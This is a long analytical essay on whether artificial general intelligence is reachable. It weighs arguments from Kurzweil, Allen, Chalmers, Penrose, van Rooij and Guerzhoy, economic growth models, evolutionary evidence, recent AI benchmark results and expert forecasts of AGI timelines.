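Allen and Greaves had two main objections. The first was that Kurzweil's law is not a law of physics. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reproduces long extracts from both sides, quotes their remark that such laws "work until they don't". The second was that faster hardware is not enough. With today's software, a faster computer only produces the same results sooner, and a singularity needs much more capable software. They thought that writing it would first require a scientific understanding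 of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals more variation to explain. They also warned that a complete description of the brain's parts would not explain how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a full diagram of its anatomy alone.

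Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen's first objection with a comparison to the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in it. In the same way, he argued, the overall trend in the price and performance of computing is smooth although individual research projects are unpredictable. He added that when one method reaches its limit, the pressure to find another grows.

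The comparison explains how a smooth trend could arise from unpredictable projects, but not why it should last. Physicists can rely on the gas laws because molecules keep behaving the same way, whereas the conditions of research keep changing as researchers use up some discoveries and make others possible. The anonymous blog post objects that Kurzweil's reasoning comes close to assuming that people will solve every future problem because they solved the earlier ones, though it admits that this may be unfair to him.

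Kurzweil answered the second objection by arguing that the brain is less complicated than it looks. Its design must fit in the genome, and he estimated the relevant information at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so at 50 million bytes, each byte would have to account for 2 million connections. The wiring must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times, with experience filling in the rest. Kurzweil added that AI systems can learn from experience too.

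This is a good reply to the claim that every structure in the brain is unique and needs its own explanation. But a short description can be very hard to find. The number of possible strings of 50 million bytes has about 120 million digits, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the one in the human genome. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies much of the machinery that turns the description into a brain.

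Replying to a similar criticism from Modis in Eden and colleagues' collection, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and argues that software has also been improving quickly. One of his examples is a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000, for a combined improvement of about 43 million times. The example shows that software can improve much faster than hardware. But programmers already knew how to solve this kind of problem in 1988, whereas Allen and Greaves were concerned with abilities that nobody knew how to program.

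AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's case against Kurzweil's date into steps and judges its key claims under-supported. In this reconstruction, people could get the necessary software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, so Allen has to show that all three are unlikely by 2045.

The claim that advanced software must wait for neuroscience has weakened since 2011, because developers trained today's language models on huge amounts of text without first having a detailed theory of human cognition. Kurzweil had noted that much of AI had already advanced without such insight, although he expected discoveries about the brain to speed up the work. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI researchers have so far avoided it. They could still face a similar slowdown when working on the abilities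 their systems lack.

The two sides hardly disagreed about whether AGI was reachable. Allen and Greaves wrote that "a massive acceleration" in understanding the brain was essential if the singularity was to happen on anything like Kurzweil's timeline. On this view, the singularity could still happen without that acceleration, but later.

### Could progress stop short because people run out of researchers?

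The possibility that progress levels off below the threshold for AGI is a more serious challenge than a slowdown. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows how this could happen in standard economic models where growth comes from new ideas. If world population shrank indefinitely, living standards in these models would stagnate as the population gradually vanished, instead of continuing to rise exponentially.

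The equation from earlier sections, A′ = g·S·A^φ, shows why. Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps them. If S stays constant, A eventually passes every finite level, however negative φ is, though this may take a very long time. With φ at −2.1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, the next doubling takes about 244 years and the one after it about 2,100.

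If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology has a ceiling, because all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's rate. Half of that work takes place in the first 69 years. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's level of technology, assuming that technology is growing by 1% a year at the start.

| Value of φ | Researchers decline by 1% a year | Researchers decline by 0.5% a year |
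|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Even φ = 1, which gives endless exponential growth when the number of researchers is constant, is not enough to prevent stagnation. If AGI required ten times today's level of technology, none of these societies would reach it, although they would keep making discoveries as long as they had researchers.

Birth rates in rich countries lend some support to the assumption of endless population decline. Jones's slides give about 1.8 births per woman in the United States and 1.7 in high-income countries as a group, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without migration. Demographers have usually expected world population to level off at 8 to 10 billion, but no known mechanism ensures that families will have just enough children for that. Jones also finds that a society can get trapped in decline if it waits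 too long to adopt the best policies.

The model is nevertheless weak evidence that AGI is out of reach. It describes the technology of the whole economy, and AGI may need far less than a doubling of that. The United Nations expects world population to grow until the 2080s, and the share of people who work in research can still rise. The ceiling matters on a timescale of centuries, and birth rates could recover in that time. AI systems might also do more of the research, in which case S would no longer depend on the number of people. But the model does show that plausible assumptions can lead to permanent stagnation, so people cannot count on progress eventually reaching any given goal.

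### Plebe and Perconti's case for a slowdown in AI

The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti raise a similar worry about AI in their chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection. They find none of the philosophical objections to human-like machine intelligence compelling, but they doubt the trend because they think AI researchers keep discovering that intelligence has more parts than anyone had realised.

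Their main example is vision. In 1959, neuroscientists discovered cells in the brain's first visual area that respond to lines at particular angles, and many people thought artificial vision would soon follow. Researchers later found that these cells handle only a small, simple part of vision. Colour, motion, depth, shape, attention and face recognition each became a separate field of research.

Plebe and Perconti turn this pattern into a model. They measure an AI system's distance from intelligence by adding up its shortfalls in every known component of intelligence. Each shortfall shrinks as research continues, but after some years a component may give rise to a new one, which starts with a shortfall of 1. If new components appear quickly enough, the total distance grows. In a second version, they assume that later components matter less and that fewer of them appear over time. The distance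 then stays at around 1 for a century.

The measured distance to general intelligence can grow while machines improve, because the list of known components is also growing. One of Plebe and Perconti's examples starts with a single, completely unsolved component, which counts as a shortfall of 1. The number of components then increases by a fifth every five years, and the shortfall in each falls by about 4% a year. After a century, there are about 38 components with a combined shortfall of about 20, but the average component is almost half solved. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that they are measuring the distance only for components that researchers know about, not the true distance to general intelligence.

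The result therefore depends on whether the list ends. If no new components appeared after the first century, the combined shortfall would drop from 20 to 1 in about 75 years and then keep falling towards zero. The human brain has a finite number of parts, so it is hard to see why the list would be infinite, though it could be very long. Under this model, a long list could make AGI distant, but AGI would be unreachable only if essential new components kept appearing forever.

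Yudkowsky replies in the same book that steeply diminishing returns do not fit the history of evolution. The first brains appeared more than 500 million years ago and *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, about 4 million years ago. If each step in intelligence were much harder than the last, the final step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than everything before it, but it took less than a hundredth of the time. This counts against a general rule that intelligence gets harder to improve. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because natural selection works without understanding what it changes. Yudkowsky also assumes, without much evidence, that the evolutionary pressure on brains was roughly constant.

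Later developments have weakened the evidence in Plebe and Perconti's chapter. In 1990 a small network learned some grammar from a vocabulary of a few words, and they wrote that no other model of language had achieved comparable results in the two decades since. They also knew of no artificial system that could design new algorithms, the ability they considered most important for a singularity. Language models can now converse on almost any subject, and OpenAI's agents complete about a third of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. One general method of training worked on many separate problems in language, which is the opposite of the branching that the chapter predicts.

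The pattern Plebe and Perconti describe may still apply to the problems that remain. As models have solved the problems in benchmarks, researchers have paid more attention to abilities that benchmarks leave out, such as working reliably for days or picking up the unwritten rules of a workplace. Plebe and Perconti describe their case as empirical, with no conclusive argument that a slowdown is built into AI research. Their case therefore depends on the record of AI progress, which since 2012 has mostly been evidence against it.

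### How slow is too slow?

A critic could accept all this and object that hardly anyone would have a reason to care whether AGI is reachable if it takes thousands of years. On the path where yearly progress equals 2/(1 + 0.05t), AGI arrives after 224 years if it needs 100 units of progress, after about 2,950 years if it needs 200, and after about 36,000 years if it needs 300.

Such delays also affect whether AGI ever arrives. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a catastrophe or a ban permanently ends AI research. The research then has about an 80% chance of lasting 224 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 2,950. Societies also change their funding priorities, and few projects have kept their funding for even three centuries.

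The pace of technological change matters to reachability at the extreme, because "reachable" requires a course of research that people could actually carry out. If AGI needed a million years of research at any pace people could manage, it would be possible in principle but unreachable. But reaching AGI does not necessarily require acceleration, since a steady or even gently falling rate of progress can cover a moderate distance in a few decades or centuries. Whether AGI is reachable depends on both how far away it is and how fast people are moving, and the history of technology provides information only about the speed.

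### Logically independent, but not unrelated

Technology could have accelerated for ten thousand years and still stop short of AGI, and AGI could be reachable without acceleration, as on three of the five paths in the table. But evidence for one claim can still change the probability of the other. For example, a patient can have a fever without malaria, or malaria without a fever at the moment, but a fever still makes malaria more likely.

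Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that advocates of AGI are as free of assumptions about technological history as they suppose. They use a looser definition of AGI, as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. They distinguish writers who treat an AI-driven transformation of society as inevitable from those, such as Bostrom, who treat it as likely. In an earlier essay, Bostrom gave two conditions for a "posthuman" future: that current technological trends continue indefinitely and that superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini suggest that even *Superintelligence* may reflect a belief that history has a direction.

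Their criticism is fair when a writer predicts that AGI will arrive soon or will transform society. The claim that AGI is reachable assumes much less, because progress could slow a great deal and still reach AGI. It does assume that progress will not level off below the threshold for AGI. Logic alone cannot establish that, so anyone who believes it must rely on evidence about AI, the brain or the future of research.

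Economic growth can provide some of this evidence. Davidson points out that strong reasons to expect world output to grow by about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out explosive growth this century, and therefore transformative AI, which in his analysis would cause such growth. He concludes that economic forecasts are not reliable enough to do this, but the inference itself is sound. It applies less directly to AGI, because in a world like Yudkowsky's fizzle people could have both AGI and ordinary growth.

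How much a slowdown should change someone's mind about AGI depends on where it occurs. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is reachable. They put the probability of a long productivity slowdown at 40% if AGI is reachable and 50% if it isn't. The two probabilities are close because productivity depends on many things besides AI. If the slowdown happens, Bayes' rule lowers their estimate only to about 76%. Now suppose they put the probability of a long slowdown in AI research at 20% if AGI is reachable and 70% if it isn't. That slowdown would lower their estimate from 80% to about 53%, and its absence would raise it to about 91%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why two decades of slow productivity growth should worry a believer in AGI much less than two decades of stalled AI research would.

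## What evidence does bear on whether AGI is reachable?

The most direct evidence about whether AGI is reachable comes from biology, the theory of computation and, increasingly since late 2025, what AI systems have done.

### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest argument that AGI is possible is that human brains have general intelligence, brains are physical systems, and whatever one physical system can do, an artificial one could do in principle. If all three premises are true, AGI is possible in principle, however slowly technology advances.

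Philosophers have mostly disputed the second premise. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers defends it by arguing that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. One possible objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little reason to think that it affects behaviour in a way engineers couldn't reproduce. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

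Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that AGI is possible, not that people could build it. Chalmers notes that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, and parents don't need to know how a brain works. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but it relies on the gravity of a mass 330,000 times the Earth's, which no engineer can copy. Moravec preferred a more encouraging comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people later achieved it by other means. Nobody can tell from the existence proof alone which comparison fits AGI better.

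### Copying a brain

Chalmers offers two arguments that go further. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a somewhat lower bar than AGI. His argument from brain emulation is:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

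He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something stops people from using the ability, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

The second premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things. The second reason relies on continued progress, but not on acceleration. An emulation needs only enough detail to produce similar behaviour, so the premise could hold even if critics are right, as they may be, that a computer cannot simulate the microscopic physics of a brain arbitrarily closely. Similar behaviour is unlikely to require that much detail, because a brain that depended on the exact state of every particle could hardly work in a warm, wet skull.

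Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) reports that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and about 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons would therefore need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, which the largest supercomputers can already perform. The most detailed models would need up to 10,000 times more than the electrically realistic one. It is much harder to find out how the neurons are connected, how strong each connection is, and which details a simulation can safely leave out.

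### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He adds that the argument requires evolution to have done this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", without supernatural help or extraordinary luck.

Evolution had a very long time and tested many animals in parallel. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵ and allow a billion years for the evolution of nervous systems. With a simple model of each neuron that takes 10³ operations per second, simulating all of this in one year would require 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their range, which covers cruder and more detailed models, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. They assume that computing improves tenfold every 6.7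 years. At that rate, reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years, and chips may never improve that much.

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Most natural selection favoured traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think a search aimed at intelligence might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient, and they see no good way to choose between these figures. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would cut the wait to about 75 years, while a saving of 25 would have put the search within reach of computers in 2012. Evolution is therefore a poor guide to how much computing AGI needs. The argument is more useful for its general claim that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard.

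A subtler objection is that people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether this was easy or almost impossible. Even if it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wonders about the odds will live on a planet where it did.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the people created. Everyone would be in one of those rooms after heads but only 1% would after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that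 your existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. This exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so the probability of heads is one-half.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since far more observers would then exist. It favours this view almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, so we have to look at the details of evolution.

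The separate evolution of intelligence in other animals is encouraging, because our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. This makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly sophisticated animal minds required great luck. It doesn't show how hard it was to get from there to human intelligence. It also doesn't show how hard it was to evolve neurons in the first place, because all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same wormlike ancestor.

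The timing of human evolution is another clue. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly 5.5 billion years in total, and people appeared after about 80% of that time. Suppose human intelligence required *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the entire habitable period. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are scattered roughly at random across the period, so the chance that they all finish in the first 80% is about 0.8ⁿ. That chance is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson also calculated, and about 1% for 20, so dozens of hard steps are unlikely.

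Under the same model, probably no more than one hard step happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If the last of seven steps came in that period, the chance that any of the other six did is below 1%. One hard step could still separate apes from humans, and the model doesn't show which steps would be hard for an engineer. The evidence from evolution makes it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard to produce, but doesn't rule it out.

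### Penrose and Searle

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer could match a human mind. The theorem implies that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. They argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can't be following such a set of rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those of a mind.

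If Penrose is right, people can do some things that computers can't. He thinks this ability comes from quantum processes in the brain that no computation can reproduce. But Chalmers points out that engineers might build a machine that used the same processes. Such a machine could be AGI even though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program could behave as if it understood without understanding anything. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that their written replies seem to come from a native speaker. Even if Searle is right, the replies are still good. If AGI means a system that matches people at cognitive tasks, his objection does not make it less reachable, although such a system might not have a mind.

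### A theorem about learning

The most ambitious recent argument against AGI is mathematical. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, which would make AGI possible in principle. But it claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that nobody could ever supply enough.

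Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed length, that meets this condition:

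probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, though not exponentially fast. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program needs to do only slightly better than that. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

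The proof relies on a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be intractable, given the standard but unproved assumption that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution. The solver sees strings of digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and has to decide whether some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked, anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method on the labelled strings and testing the resulting program on new ones. Doing better than a coin toss would show that the labels are predictable, and repeated failure would show that they aren't. So, under the same assumption, no such learning method exists.

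Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that being possible in principle is of no practical use.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The puzzle can involve examples from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources designed to be unpredictable. The proof therefore rules out a learning method that works on all such sources. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules.

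Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to simpler tasks. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although researchers achieved this in 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Those successes depended on the right inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others. The blogger segyges similarly argues in *counting arguments and ai* that the problems people want to solve are not a random selection from all possible problems.

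The theorem could still apply to AGI if someone proved that human behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as those in the puzzle. People can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, so their behaviour might contain such patterns. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But AGI doesn't need to predict it, because people can't either. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say the puzzle has no special connection to human cognition.

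Guerzhoy's criticism is convincing, so the theorem isn't a good reason to think that AGI is out of reach. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and nobody knows whether the right inductive biases for AGI exist or whether people could find them. The theorem concerns learning from examples of behaviour, so even without the flaw it would not apply to a brain emulation built from measurements of neurons.

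### What AI systems can already do

The strongest new evidence comes from tests of AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

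That month, AI also found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* certifies the proof as correct. It is by the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's model Claude for much of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

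This shows that a computer can contribute decisively to mathematics that the best human mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 160 years. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that systems trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. It doesn't refute Penrose, whose argument is about statements that a given set of rules can never prove.

Such successes raise the probability that AGI is reachable by eliminating possible obstacles. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is unreachable, divided equally among ten possible obstacles, only one of which can be the real one. If one of these is that machines can't do original mathematics, eliminating it lowers the 50% to about 47%. Eliminating five lowers it to about 33%. Many successes of different kinds should therefore change this person's mind much more than a single success, however spectacular.

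The successes so far are not as varied as AGI would require. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training and testing AI. Freelance projects are much more varied, but they can be specified in advance and delivered as files. The best agent's work was still worse than the professional's on nearly three-fifths of them. The index does not test whether a system could join a company and get better at the job over a year, and it does not cover physical work. AGI doesn't need a body, but people use a lot of intelligence to judge distances, handle unfamiliar objects and plan movements.

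How much these gaps matter depends on which tasks count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if tasks can be weighted in any way, a system's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 95% on 99 tasks and zero on the hundredth averages about 94% when the tasks count equally, but zero if only the last one counts. A claim that a system is AGI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and how much each counts.

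Researchers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, mainly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet that standard and still fall well short of a stricter one, which is to match people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues find that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people using the same definition and data still disagree.

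### Doubts about present methods

Sceptics about current AI have a reasonable case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Models have improved since, but neither the proof nor the freelance score shows that these weaknesses have gone. Developers also usually stop changing a model's internal settings once they release it, so the model can keep notes about a job but doesn't build up skill through practice as a new employee does.

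Van Rooij and colleagues add that AI systems often seem human-like in casual tests but fail more rigorous ones. They quote the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who accepted that AI was climbing quickly but asked whether it was climbing the right hill. If present methods can't produce reliable judgement or lasting learning, more computing power and data might make AI systems ever better at mathematics and programming without producing AGI.

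The claim that AGI won't come from present methods is much weaker than the claim that it won't come at all. In 1972, when most AI programs followed explicit symbolic rules, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work that way. As Chalmers notes, this left open the possibility of machines that work more like networks of neurons. Today's language models are artificial neural networks, so Dreyfus could have been right about the programs of his day even if AGI is reachable.

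A sceptic who wants to show that AGI is unreachable by any method needs an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented yet. One such argument is that people have nonphysical minds that no machine could imitate, but there is little evidence for this. It is more plausible that AGI requires several further discoveries, at least one of which people will never make. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows everything that is missing. But evolution produced human brains from simple nervous systems without any understanding, so at least one route to general intelligence doesn't require a brilliant insight at every step.

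## If not whether, does the pace of change tell us when, and could AI change the pace?

The pace of change is better evidence about when people might build AGI than about whether they can. Progress in AI matters far more for the date than progress in technology generally. AI systems may change the pace by taking over the research that improves them.

### Dates that come from trends

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in the mid-2040s. By singularity he means a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, as Fisher and Severini explain. He got these dates by extending trends, mainly the falling price of computation, so a slowdown would push them back. If human-level AI requires a thousandfold rise in computing power per dollar, which is about ten doublings, it would take 10 years at one year per doubling but 30 years at three. Evidence that chips are improving more slowly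 than Kurzweil assumed is therefore a strong argument against his dates, but not against AGI being reachable.

A trend is useless for predicting the date of an event it has little to do with. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a reasonable measure of industrial power in 1904, but Adams could not have used even a perfect forecast of coal production to predict when anyone would build a computer.

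### Progress per year and progress per unit of effort

Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose case for an intelligence explosion doesn't assume accelerating technology, illustrate another problem with extending trends. A man starts digging a ten-kilometre ditch and finishes 100 metres on the first day. At that rate, the job will take 100 days. But if 20 more people join him on the second day and dig as fast as he does, they will finish in less than five more days. Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that forecasters should estimate how much progress each unit of research effort produces and how much effort people will put in:

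progress per year = progress per unit of effort × units of effort per year

Either part can change. If the 21 diggers hit ground ten times as hard, they dig only 210 metres a day and need about 47 days for the rest of the ditch. Each person's productivity has fallen by 90%, yet the ditch takes about half as long as the first day's progress suggested. In the same way, the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found doesn't show that AGI is further away than the trend implies, unless research effort no longer rises fast enough to compensate.

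Trends in AI research are a better guide to the date of AGI than trends in the whole economy. If total research effort grew by 3% a year and AI research effort grew by 30%, then after a decade total effort would have risen by about a third and AI effort almost 14-fold. Productivity statistics would hardly show the difference if AI were a small part of the economy.

Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to AI have predictive value. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, investors are risking their own money, and AI performance has improved fairly regularly as developers have scaled up training. These inputs alone can't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing power or research it requires.

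The size of the world economy limits how long effort can keep growing quickly. If AI development used 1% of world output, and spending on it grew by 50% a year while output grew by 3%, its share would reach 10% after about six years. Spending couldn't keep growing that fast for much longer. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time spending levels off, yearly progress will probably slow, unless each unit of effort becomes more productive.

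### What forecasters expect

AGI forecasters often predict different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicts the date of "minimal AGI", an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover all of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

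Legg estimated a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was too early to claim that anyone had achieved AGI, a claim executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently made. According to The Decoder, he would accept that a system had reached AGI if it passed tests of all the cognitive tasks people typically do and teams with full access to it could find no weak point after months of searching.

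Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, has repeatedly moved his AGI forecast earlier. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes this partly to progress in AI agents. He also lists unsolved problems, including memory and learning continuously from experience. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

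These dates are close to Kurzweil's 2029. If they prove right, he will deserve credit for his forecast, and the growth of computing will have been a useful guide. But that would not confirm his law about technology as a whole, because the forecast did not depend on it.

Surveys of researchers have given later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Slow adoption by companies might explain part of this 69-year gap, but the gap also suggests that people's answers depend heavily on the question. The survey came before reasoning models and most of the recent progress in AI agents.

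Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this in large part on the pace of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

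Patel expects AI research to follow the same path. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not they lead to new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. He argues that they could have found it two years earlier by combining existing ideas, which is the kind of work AI does well.

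The comparison with mathematics is weaker for testing ideas. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but a training method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, which can take weeks and cost a great deal. Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies, including METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Over one summer, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. This increase shows that researchers are adopting AI quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research is going.

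Other forecasters disagree mainly about what happens when AI does the research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve its own software so quickly that about ten years of progress happens in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that faster progress will then remove many of current systems' weaknesses.

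Erdil expects that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo can agree about how quickly AI has improved so far and still give very different dates, because they disagree about how strongly AI research will feed back on itself.

Small differences in this feedback have large effects. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, makes this point and warns that some people have overreacted to METR's report. Suppose AGI requires eight more doublings of some ability, and the first takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AGI is 32 months away. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 23 months away. If each takes 10% more, it is 46 months away. After the first two or three doublings, a forecaster could hardly tell these paths apart.

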